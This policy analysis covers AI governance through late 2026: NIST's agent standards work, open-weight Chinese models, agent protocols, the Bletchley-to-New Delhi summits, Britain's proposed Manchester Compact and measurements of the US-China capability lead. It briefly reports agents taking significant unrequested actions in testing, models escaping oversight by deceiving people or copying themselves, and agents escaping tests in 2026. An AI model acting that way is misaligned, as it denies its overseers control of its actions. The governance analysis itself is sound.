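The US government has not chosen an agent protocol, as it once chose OSI over TCP/IP. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, launched a programme on 17 February 2026 to support the companies that write them. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three aims:

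- Help industry to develop standards for agents, and promote American leadership in international standards bodies.
- Support open-source protocols that a community of developers writes and maintains.
- Pay for and carry out research on the security and identity of agents.

The announcement combines the practical goal of agents that work together safely with a national one, "cementing U.S. dominance at the technological frontier".

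NIST has since published questions and guidance but has not finished a standard. In February, its concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026) asked what information an agent's identity should include, whether the identity should expire when the task ends, and how to issue and cancel an agent's keys. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST then published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), which argues for a strong identity system, and, in October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). On 9 November it released a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI agents and defences against them (NIST, 2026), which it hopes will inform later standards. Comments close on 18 December.

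NIST also worked with two security agencies, NSA and CISA, on *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). Its ten voluntary practices deal with agents that, during training or testing, take significant actions nobody told them to take. The practices include monitoring the agents, keeping evidence and notifying the government.

Voluntary guidance can become compulsory in practice if large customers insist on it. The law firm Pillsbury expects that the initiative may lead to guidance that influences procurement requirements. As a precedent, Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026) describe in *Position* how an American executive order and later purchasing rules made the software bill of materials, a list of the components in a program, a common requirement without a treaty. The government's OSI mandate failed partly because few suppliers had products to sell. A purchasing rule on agent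 identity would have a better chance, since agencies could apply it to protocols already in wide use.

### Can a free model become the default?

Chinese companies have released many of the most capable open-weight models. Wong and Fedasiuk describe them as cheaper than American models and increasingly popular worldwide, although the United States still leads at the frontier. Zhu, Sinkkonen and Mattlin trace China's open-source policy to the mid-2000s in *Strategic technology competition revisited*. Open-source software makes China less dependent on American suppliers and lets companies process data on their own servers, which helps them comply with Chinese data law. The government also hopes to draw foreign developers into a system centred on China, so that its standards spread through use when committees will not adopt them.

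Whether a slightly worse model can win customers depends on what its mistakes cost. Suppose a company sorts a million customer emails a year. The best closed model costs $40,000 in fees and gets 98 percent right, while a free one costs $20,000 to run and gets 95 percent right. If each mistake costs 50 cents, the total is $50,000 for the closed model and $45,000 for the free one. If the company is checking contracts instead and each mistake costs $5, the totals are $140,000 and $270,000. A free model that stays close to the frontier can therefore become the usual choice for routine work, while the leader keeps the work where mistakes are expensive.

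But such a default is easy to leave. Companies can exchange emails without using the same model, unlike computers, which need shared internet protocols to exchange data. A popular model does attract guides, software and modified versions, but this is a weaker kind of network effect. Suppose a newer free model gets 97 percent of the emails right. Switching would save the company $10,000 a year, so it would recover the $5,000 cost of retesting in six months. A company that had adapted the old model with its own data would pay more to switch.

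Popularity is also hard to measure. The usual figures are shares of downloads and of derivatives, which are modified versions published by other developers. But one download by a hosting company may serve millions of people, while thousands of others are used for only a single test. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues thought that weaknesses in basic research still limited Chinese companies' ability to set de facto standards through the market, except in particular applications.

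A company that releases a model's weights cannot cut off copies that people have already downloaded, or inspect what they do with them. It can influence users mainly through what the model learned in training.

### Political content

Chinese rules require models offered to the public in China to reflect "core socialist values". Wong and Fedasiuk report that DeepSeek's models refuse to discuss the events of 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the Tiananmen Square protests, and repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan. When researchers downloaded the models and removed the basic filters, the answers still followed the official line, which suggests that this bias comes partly from training.

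This resembles the Brussels effect, since China's content rules shape the model's answers even when it is used abroad. The rules hardly matter to a company that uses the model to sort emails, though they matter a great deal to a school that uses it to answer questions about history. Users can also retrain an open-weight model to change its answers, which they cannot do with a closed one, but many probably won't bother, especially if they never ask about China.

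### ISO, IEC and China's proposals

ISO and IEC set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023 and describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. It requires them to adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, and review their own performance. Outside auditors can certify organisations that comply.

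The certificate covers the organisation's procedures and does not limit what a model may do, so a company could follow every procedure and still sell a model that makes serious mistakes. Wasi and colleagues make a similar point about ISO 27001, the older information security standard. It governs how a company manages security, whereas rules for AI must also address a model's output, which can change from one use to the next. They propose a machine-readable label that would report each system's bias, energy use and data sources. They also warn that established companies can capture a standard and that small firms may be unable to afford compliance.

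China is very active in these bodies. Wong and Fedasiuk cite a Chinese government report that the country submitted 505 proposals to ISO and IEC in 2025, many of them about AI and the internet, and tried to lead work on 285 international standards, many more than in 2024. They think China may gain a first-mover advantage, especially if the United States keeps its distance from multilateral bodies. But they acknowledge disagreement over whether the numbers reflect technical strength or an effort to maximise volume.

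Proposals are a poor measure of influence for much the same reasons as patent counts. A proposal only starts the work on a standard, and other members can reject or rewrite it. Zhu and colleagues note that Chinese proposals have met growing scepticism in international standards bodies. A better measure would be how many proposals became published standards and, where other delegations had objected, how much of the Chinese text remained.

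The number of projects a country leads still matters somewhat, because a country that leads hundreds is present for the early decisions, which Büthe and Mattli found to matter most. Leadership in these bodies is a stated aim of the American initiative, but three months after its launch Wong and Fedasiuk described the Trump administration as still treating the bodies as an impediment to innovation.

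An earlier Chinese attempt shows that a large home market can keep a national standard in use without displacing one that the rest of the world already uses. In 2003 the government planned to require every wireless device sold in China to include WAPI, its own Wi-Fi security system. According to Zhu and colleagues, the plan almost led to a dispute at the World Trade Organization. China gave way, and Wi-Fi became the standard there too, although government departments and some other institutions still have to use WAPI.

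### Which choices are about governance?

Agent protocols mostly settle routine technical matters. Since July 2026, for example, each MCP request has carried all the information a server needs to process it, so a busy service can send the request to any free machine. This saves money but gives no one new rights or duties. Other protocol choices determine who can act, on whose behalf and with whose permission.

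Suppose a traveller's agent asks a travel agency's agent to book a hotel, and the agency's agent uses the hotel's booking tool. The hotel can check the agency's credentials but may not know who the traveller is. If the traveller later denies ordering the room, someone has to show what the traveller asked for and approved.

The data company Eon used A2A in its own assistant. It reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough information about sources for a second person to check an answer. Eon would still choose A2A. When Google donated the protocol, it named agent identity, delegated authority and governance policy among the subjects that still needed open standards. The Linux Foundation has since taken on the Agent Name Service, a project to help agents find and verify one another.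 If nearly everyone came to rely on one such directory, its operator would have some of the power that came with control of the internet's root.

MCP now lets a tool pause for the user's approval before a consequential step, such as a payment or a deletion. *MCP Servers Now Carry Their Own Playbooks* (Smith, 2026) describes this feature and another that lets a tool's maker send an agent instructions on how to use the tool. Because the maker decides when the tool requests approval, it has some influence over how other companies' agents behave.

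A protocol can enforce a rule well only if a message that breaks the rule fails.

| Choice | Position in late 2026 | Could a protocol enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Message format | Largely settled | Yes, because other messages fail |
| Identity of the calling agent | Several accepted ways to log in | Yes, by refusing callers without credentials |
| Identity of the person asking | A2A does not carry it | Mostly, if companies agree on who issues identities |
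| Approval of risky actions | MCP tools can ask for it | Partly, because an application could answer without showing the question to anyone |
| Records of what happened | A2A carries too little to check an answer | Partly, because a company could delete its records |
| Liability for harm | Neither protocol assigns it | No, this depends on contracts and courts |

The maintainers of MCP and A2A could therefore have real influence over identity, some over permissions and records, and very little over liability. They can still affect what evidence a court will have in a liability case. The Agent Payments Protocol, which more than 60 organisations support, already works with a shopping protocol that records cryptographic proof of the user's consent to a purchase.

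Governments have left much of this undecided. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for limiting what AI systems may do, for governing open-source AI or for reporting incidents. Until countries have such arrangements, the companies that write and install the protocols will make many of these choices, mostly without having to persuade a government.

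## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Geneva

Governments have discussed the most capable AI systems mainly at four summits, which Britain, South Korea, France and India hosted between November 2023 and February 2026. Britain started the series although it was well behind the United States and China in AI. As host, it could choose the subject and the guests and circulate the first papers. Later hosts could do the same, and by the fourth summit the subject Britain chose had almost disappeared from the official texts.

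### Britain chooses the subject

The British government published five objectives for the Bletchley Park summit on 4 September 2023, two months before it met. The first was a shared understanding of the risks of "frontier AI", meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the best existing ones. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists the papers that followed. On 25 October Britain published a discussion paper on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and two days later a guide to safety practices for developers. On the same day seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, published their own safety policies, which the government told Parliament it had encouraged them to do. When about 150 participants arrived on 1 November, Britain had already written most of the material they would discuss.

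The G7 group of rich democracies had just agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, and President Biden had signed an executive order on AI safety that week. Even without Britain, some international statement on AI risk would probably have appeared. Britain's more distinctive contribution was to invite China, which does not belong to the G7, and to focus on the most serious risks.

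Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They agreed that frontier models had the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" (UK government, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). The signatories promised to study the risks together, develop their own policies and meet again in 2024. They accepted no limits on any model and noted that national approaches might differ.

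On the second day, a smaller group of countries and companies agreed that governments should test new models before release. Britain also announced two projects it could start on its own. One was the AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test models and do research. The other was a report on the state of the science, which it commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. Countries at the summit nominated experts to advise him.

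Participants also raised more ambitious ideas and left them for later summits. Several wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Others suggested requiring developers to prove a model safe before deploying it, having governments test models during training, and requiring an infallible off-switch for any AI in critical infrastructure. No later summit made any of these ideas mandatory.

### Seoul adds thresholds and company promises

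Britain co-chaired the second summit, in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024, and so had another chance to influence the agenda. South Korea gave innovation and inclusivity the same standing as safety. Leaders of ten countries and the EU declared their support for safety institutes and said they wanted to link them in an international network. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts.

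The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more specific statement on severe risks. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help someone make chemical or biological weapons and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. They planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks became severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

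China took part in the ministers' discussions but did not sign, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* confirms. Brazil and Ireland, which had signed at Bletchley, did not sign either, while Mexico and New Zealand were new signatories. The published texts do not explain China's decision. It may have disliked the thresholds, or the decision to launch the network through a small group of American allies and partners.

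Sixteen companies from the United States, China, Europe and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit, explaining how they would measure risks and which they would refuse to take. The companies set their own thresholds, so even a reckless company could keep the promise. By February 2025 more organisations had joined, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

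### Paris turns to investment

France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen launched a plan to mobilise €200 billion, including a €20 billion fund for very large computing centres, according to the Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025). Silicon Republic's *Key takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* put the total pledged at more than €300 billion.

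The closing statement dealt with access to AI, open models, jobs and energy use. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the companies' voluntary commitments. The ministers in Seoul had hoped to have proposals for severe-risk thresholds by then, but the statement included no thresholds. Nine countries, including France, India, Kenya and Germany, set up a platform to support AI projects in the public interest.

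The Prime Minister of Canada's copy of the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission as signatories. Press reports of 60 countries apparently counted the last two as countries. Digital Watch's copy (2025) has 73 entries because it adds companies, universities and international organisations, and it lists Estonia twice.

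China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain refused. The American vice president, J. D. Vance, told the summit that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*. The British government made nearly the opposite complaint, that the statement did not deal adequately with the harder questions of national security and lacked practical clarity on global governance, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

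Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to identify what in the text the government disagreed with. The statement has one short paragraph on safety, which fits the British complaint. But Britain had signed weak texts before, and a trade association for British AI companies welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved the chance to work closely with American partners. Britain probably refused partly to stay close to the Trump administration.

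### New Delhi and the count of signatories

India hosted the fourth summit, the first in a developing country, from 16 to 21 February 2026. It admitted about 300,000 people, whereas Bletchley had been a closed meeting. Like France, India used its summit to attract investment. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports a boost of $200 billion, and *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, by the American think tank IAPS, cites the government's figure of more than $250 billion in infrastructure pledges.

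The New Delhi Declaration is about spreading the use of AI, with passages on affordable access, training, energy and scientific research. It does not contain the words "risk" or "safety". "Voluntary" appears ten times, usually describing a platform or a set of principles that the signatories "take note of". AI companies also made new promises to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to test their models in more languages. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) describes these promises as voluntary. Both are useful, but neither would stop a company from releasing a dangerous model.

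News reports disagree about the number of signatories because governments kept joining after the summit closed:

- On 21 February the total was 88, made up of 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (2026).
- By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had raised it to 91, according to Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).
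- The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

The official figure is therefore 92, although many reports still give 88 or 91.

The United States, China, Russia, Iran and Cuba all signed. A text that all five can accept is unlikely to restrict any of them. But Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the other governments, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). He said that a focus on safety and speculative risks protected established companies and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also suspected that the summits' changes of name, from safety to action to impact, were largely cosmetic.

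Brookings thinks the American signature may show some openness to voluntary cooperation. That is plausible, but the United States gave up nothing by signing. Much of Kratsios's speech promoted American chips and models, and endorsing the host's declaration probably helped him sell them.

### Severe risk in the four texts

| Summit | Closest wording to severe risk | What signatories agreed to do | United States | China |
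|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Study the risks, write national policies, meet again | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers) | "severe risks could be posed" by models that help make weapons or "evade human oversight" | Work with companies on thresholds before the next summit | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | "the risks of AI to information integrity" | Keep addressing those risks, continue work on transparency | Did not sign | Signed |
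| New Delhi, February 2026 | "potential security aspects" | Take note of voluntary tools and guidance | Signed | Signed |

The Bletchley Park and New Delhi texts are the only ones that both the United States and China signed. The Bletchley Park text described the danger in strong terms but imposed almost no duties. In Seoul, ministers added a task with a target date, and China did not sign. The New Delhi text left out both the strong description and the task, and both countries signed it.

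The pattern suggests that a host can get agreement on a warning more easily than on a task, though four meetings are too few to establish a rule and the hosts invited different numbers of countries. It also weakens the case for calling Bletchley a breakthrough with China, since China accepted a description of the risk there but did not join the Seoul plan to define it.

Eighteen countries signed all four texts, counting the ministers' statement as the Seoul text. They include France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and Kenya, but not the United States, China or Britain.

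### The institutes change their names

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, took this as evidence that other countries were moving away from thinking about AI in terms of safety. The American AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration had set up after Bletchley, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation later that year.

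The British institute changed less than Richards thought. In November 2026 it was still studying whether anyone can control very capable models. It said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that nobody had reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The American centre changed more, and one of its main projects is now the agent standards initiative, which aims for American technological dominance.

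The two institutes also stayed in contact. In March 2026 the American centre was still convening the international network of institutes planned in Seoul, according to Brookings. The network can compare testing methods and share findings, but it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

The scientific report has kept closest to its original purpose. Bengio's team published an interim version before the Seoul summit and a new edition before New Delhi, where he presented it in person. The latest edition covers the evidence on agents, tests for dangerous abilities, and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take a specified precaution if its model passes a given threshold. It also notes where the evidence is weak and benchmarks are immature. Delegates in New Delhi therefore had access to a detailed account of severe risks, but their governments endorsed a text that did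 not mention them.

Company frameworks have a more mixed record. IAPS found after the New Delhi summit that several signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not published the frameworks they had promised, a year after the deadline. It also found that companies differed in transparency and in how far they let outsiders test their models. Companies faced no penalty for breaking their promises. The EU's code of practice has since given the frameworks some legal weight for the companies that signed it.

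Britain's most durable achievements were those that needed the least agreement. It could pay for an institute and a report every year, whoever hosted the next summit. The thresholds depended on the next host, and France did not take them up.

### Did safety disappear?

Brookings argues that safety has survived as a practical matter of testing and standards. In April 2025, the US government told federal agencies to prioritize AI that is "safe, secure, and resilient". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a system through which companies report how they manage risks under the G7's code of conduct. It launched the system at the Paris summit and is working on a second version. In New Delhi, side events covered the difficulty of testing models that score near the maximum on existing benchmarks.

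This is a fair correction to the view that governments lost interest. But the work Brookings describes mostly concerns whether systems are reliable and whether companies disclose what they do. It leaves open what should happen if a model proves too dangerous to release, a question the ministers in Seoul had started to address.

At the New Delhi summit, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested that early forms of superintelligence could be a couple of years away and called for an international body for AI like the IAEA. The IAEA had American uranium to offer in return for inspections. An AI agency would need something comparable, such as chips or access to models.

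### Why the subject changed

The Seoul texts of May 2024 already call the next meeting the "AI Action Summit", so France had decided to broaden the summits' subject almost six months before the American election. The Trump administration therefore probably did not cause that change. The change of administration does explain why the United States refused to sign in Paris and renamed its institute. It may also explain why nobody revived the thresholds, since most of the companies concerned are American.

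Commercial competition probably mattered more to the hosts. Britain had few reasons to expect large investments from a meeting about catastrophic risk. France and India wanted companies to build data centres and laboratories, and a summit with hundreds of executives was a good place to announce these projects. Three weeks before the Paris summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, which made governments more anxious about falling behind.

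Developing countries had their own reasons to want a different agenda. According to the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres warned at the Paris summit of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". An Indonesian delegate had used the same words in the 1950s negotiations over the IAEA. Only three African countries signed at Bletchley Park, compared with 12 in New Delhi. In NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*, Jakob Mökander of the Tony Blair Institute welcomes India's refusal to treat AI as a race between the United States and China.

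These demands explain what the later hosts added to the agenda much better than what they removed. Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, India and Indonesia all signed the Seoul statement on severe risk. At Bletchley Park, Britain and its partners had also announced £80 million for AI projects in Africa, so one summit could cover both severe risk and development. A host could have kept severe risk on the agenda without losing most developing countries.

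The host's own interests are therefore the best single explanation for the change of subject, and the American change of government made it harder to return to the earlier one. This is a weakness of agenda-setting as a source of influence, because the summits have no permanent draft and each host starts again. In the nuclear talks of the 1950s, by contrast, the American draft remained the basis for negotiation until governments adopted a statute.

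### Forums run by the UN and China

In Paris the signatories also confirmed their support for two UN projects that governments had agreed to in the Global Digital Compact of 2024. The first is an independent scientific panel. Guterres said in February 2026 that it had been formed, according to an AFP report in TheNigeriaLawyer. The second is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in July 2026 and is open to every UN member, so developing countries do not need an invitation.

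In New Delhi, five months before the dialogue met, Kratsios criticised it for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". Without American support it may end up like the Internet Governance Forum, which meets every year but decides nothing. The new panel may have more effect as a source of evidence, though it will partly overlap with Bengio's report.

China has tried to create a forum of its own. In July 2025, at its annual World AI Conference in Shanghai, it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its premier, Li Qiang, has described AI as a "public good" that can benefit developing countries. But IAPS noted that China's representative at the New Delhi summit, Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, promoted the Shanghai conference without mentioning the proposed organisation. China also sent a smaller delegation than it had sent to Paris. The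 summit coincided with Chinese New Year, so this may not have been a change of policy.

China supports international governance of AI in principle and has proposed a body to carry it out, while the United States rejects such bodies and promotes its own technology through arrangements such as Pax Silica. Both can still sign a text like New Delhi's because it gives no organisation any power.

### The Manchester Compact

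Britain is now trying to return the subject it chose in 2023 to the international agenda. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He also said there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on a British ministry the week before. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a plan to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

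The G20's membership is more useful to Britain than that of the summits, because it includes the United States, China and India. But Britain has less control there, since it cannot choose the members and G20 leaders normally adopt texts by consensus. Suppose Britain wants strong commitments on severe risk, close to requiring independent checks on every advanced model, and the United States will accept only much weaker ones. At a summit like the one in Paris, the host could publish the stronger text and let the United States refuse to sign. In the G20, Britain would probably have to choose between the weaker text and no text.

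An agreement without the United States would have little value because it would leave out most of the leading developers. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on safeguards against losing control of AI but needs the support of both the United States and China.

Britain has one advantage it lacked in 2023. AI agents escaped from tests this year, so governments may find the absence of rules less acceptable. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, a proposer can obtain more when the status quo is less acceptable. Incident disclosure looks like the most promising part of the compact, because it asks companies to report what has happened without limiting what they build. Independent checks will be harder because the American government has rejected global governance outright.

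Britain has also put these talks ahead of its own AI law. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had called for in September. A British law would cover only products and companies within Britain's reach, so the government has some reason to try for a wider agreement first. But this lets other governments delay British regulation by negotiating slowly. Britain would have a stronger case if it already required at home the checks it wants others to accept. The United States similarly made its nuclear customers accept inspections before the IAEA existed.

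### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will host the next AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency. The Swiss government set out a broad outline for the summit in August 2026, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports. Switzerland is one of the 18 countries that signed all four texts, and IAPS sees it as a traditional consensus builder.

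Switzerland could help Britain by putting incident reporting or the Seoul thresholds on the agenda, which would give the G20 a draft that many governments had already discussed. The risk is that the United States and China might refuse to sign, and a host usually wants both signatures. If Switzerland follows India's example and seeks as many signatories as possible, Britain will have to get its compact through the G20 without that help.

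## The size of the AI lead and proposals to convert it into rules

Britain needs American support for its Manchester Compact mainly because American companies lead in AI. Most estimates from 2026 put the best American models between four and nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones. Several writers have proposed ways for the United States, alone or with other democracies, to use this modest lead to settle how the world governs AI. Some of their plans need a much larger lead.

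### Measuring the gap in months

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model that has led the index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that has ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch AI has also compared open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights their makers keep private. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and treated an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. This test is generous to open models,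 and the gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright.

Under the stricter test, Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April with a score of 151.6. That beat the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, but Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloads Chinese models and tests them on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In a separate test, CAISI put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind.

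Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested models on 70 narrow hacking tasks. Two Chinese open-weight models matched American ones released four and five months before them. In the institute's 2025 tests, open models had lagged by six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which uses different tests, gives a gap of six to seven months in cyber abilities in October 2026.

| Measured by | Comparison | Gap |
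|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open-weight models, cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | American models and DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | American models and GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 months, or 4 in cyber |
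| UK AISI | Closed and open-weight models, cyber tasks, July 2026 | 4–5 months |

### What the months leave out

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds open models four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern. On a public set of programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

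Percentage gaps can therefore mislead. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 percent. But every model in CAISI's main comparison scored at least 95 percent on the three mathematics tests, which could therefore hardly detect a gap of any size.

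The lead also varies by task. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in a ranking of front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described the release as resetting the AI race overnight. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model well behind in hacking. In 41 tests of attacks on a browser engine, it never ran its own code on the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 on average.

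Epoch warns that its figures may understate the gap because leading companies hold back some of their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. On the other hand, CAISI tested American models with some safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. A foreign company that wants help with security testing may get more from a weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

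Computing capacity may be a better guide to the future than indexes of model quality, none of which count it. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, export controls have left China with a large and growing deficit in computing power. American private investment in AI was $285.9 billion, 23 times China's, although that comparison leaves out state money. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* finds that Chinese start-ups are short of chips and capital.

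The indexes also don't measure adoption. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reported that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that no American open-weight model offered the price and performance customers wanted.

### Copying by distillation

Some of China's progress may depend on the American lead. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers to many questions. This costs much less than developing the same abilities independently. The House committee found that much of China's "apparent progress" rested on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms were helping to supply the training data. CNAS calls this a campaign to get around the chip shortage.

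Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) replies that the whole industry accepts distillation and that the American response is political. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Accounts differ on how much of China's progress it explains. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

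Kimi K3's uneven results are consistent with heavy copying of American models' answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the model's weakness in hacking. American companies block much offensive hacking work, so their public models give fewer hacking answers to copy. But the model might also be weak in hacking because its developer was short of chips and trained it mainly for commercial coding.

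If distillation matters a great deal, a leader weakens its own lead by selling access to its models. It can limit or monitor accounts, and Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the crackdown on distillation and the chip controls could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. But tighter access also gives foreign customers another reason to choose an open-weight model.

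### Faster progress at Anthropic

The lead could also grow if AI speeds up research at the companies that already have the best models. On 5 November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

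A lead measured in months would reflect such a change only after a delay. Suppose a leader and a follower both improve by one unit a month, and the follower is seven months, or seven units, behind. The leader then doubles its speed. Seven months later, the leader has gained 14 units and the follower seven, so the gap has doubled to 14 units. But the lead is still seven months, because the follower has only now reached the level the leader had when it sped up. After another seven months, the lead is ten and a half months.

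The example assumes that the follower doesn't speed up too. METR studied one company, and Chinese developers can also use AI in their research.

### Intelsat for AGI

William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, proposes an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people. He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI" in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He thinks the specifics are almost certainly wrong but wants a proposal concrete enough to criticise.

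The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and four countries that matter to chipmaking: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and votes, and the other founders would hold a combined 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to all countries that follow the rules, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. A simple majority would settle most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as which values the AI should follow and whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

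The founders' 67 percent would only just clear the two-thirds threshold, so if any of the larger founders refused, the United States would need votes from outside the group. Companies that buy equity get no votes. If they bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, and could meet the threshold alone. The only remaining check would be the requirement that six of the nine founders consent, unless the treaty fixed the US voting share at 52 percent.

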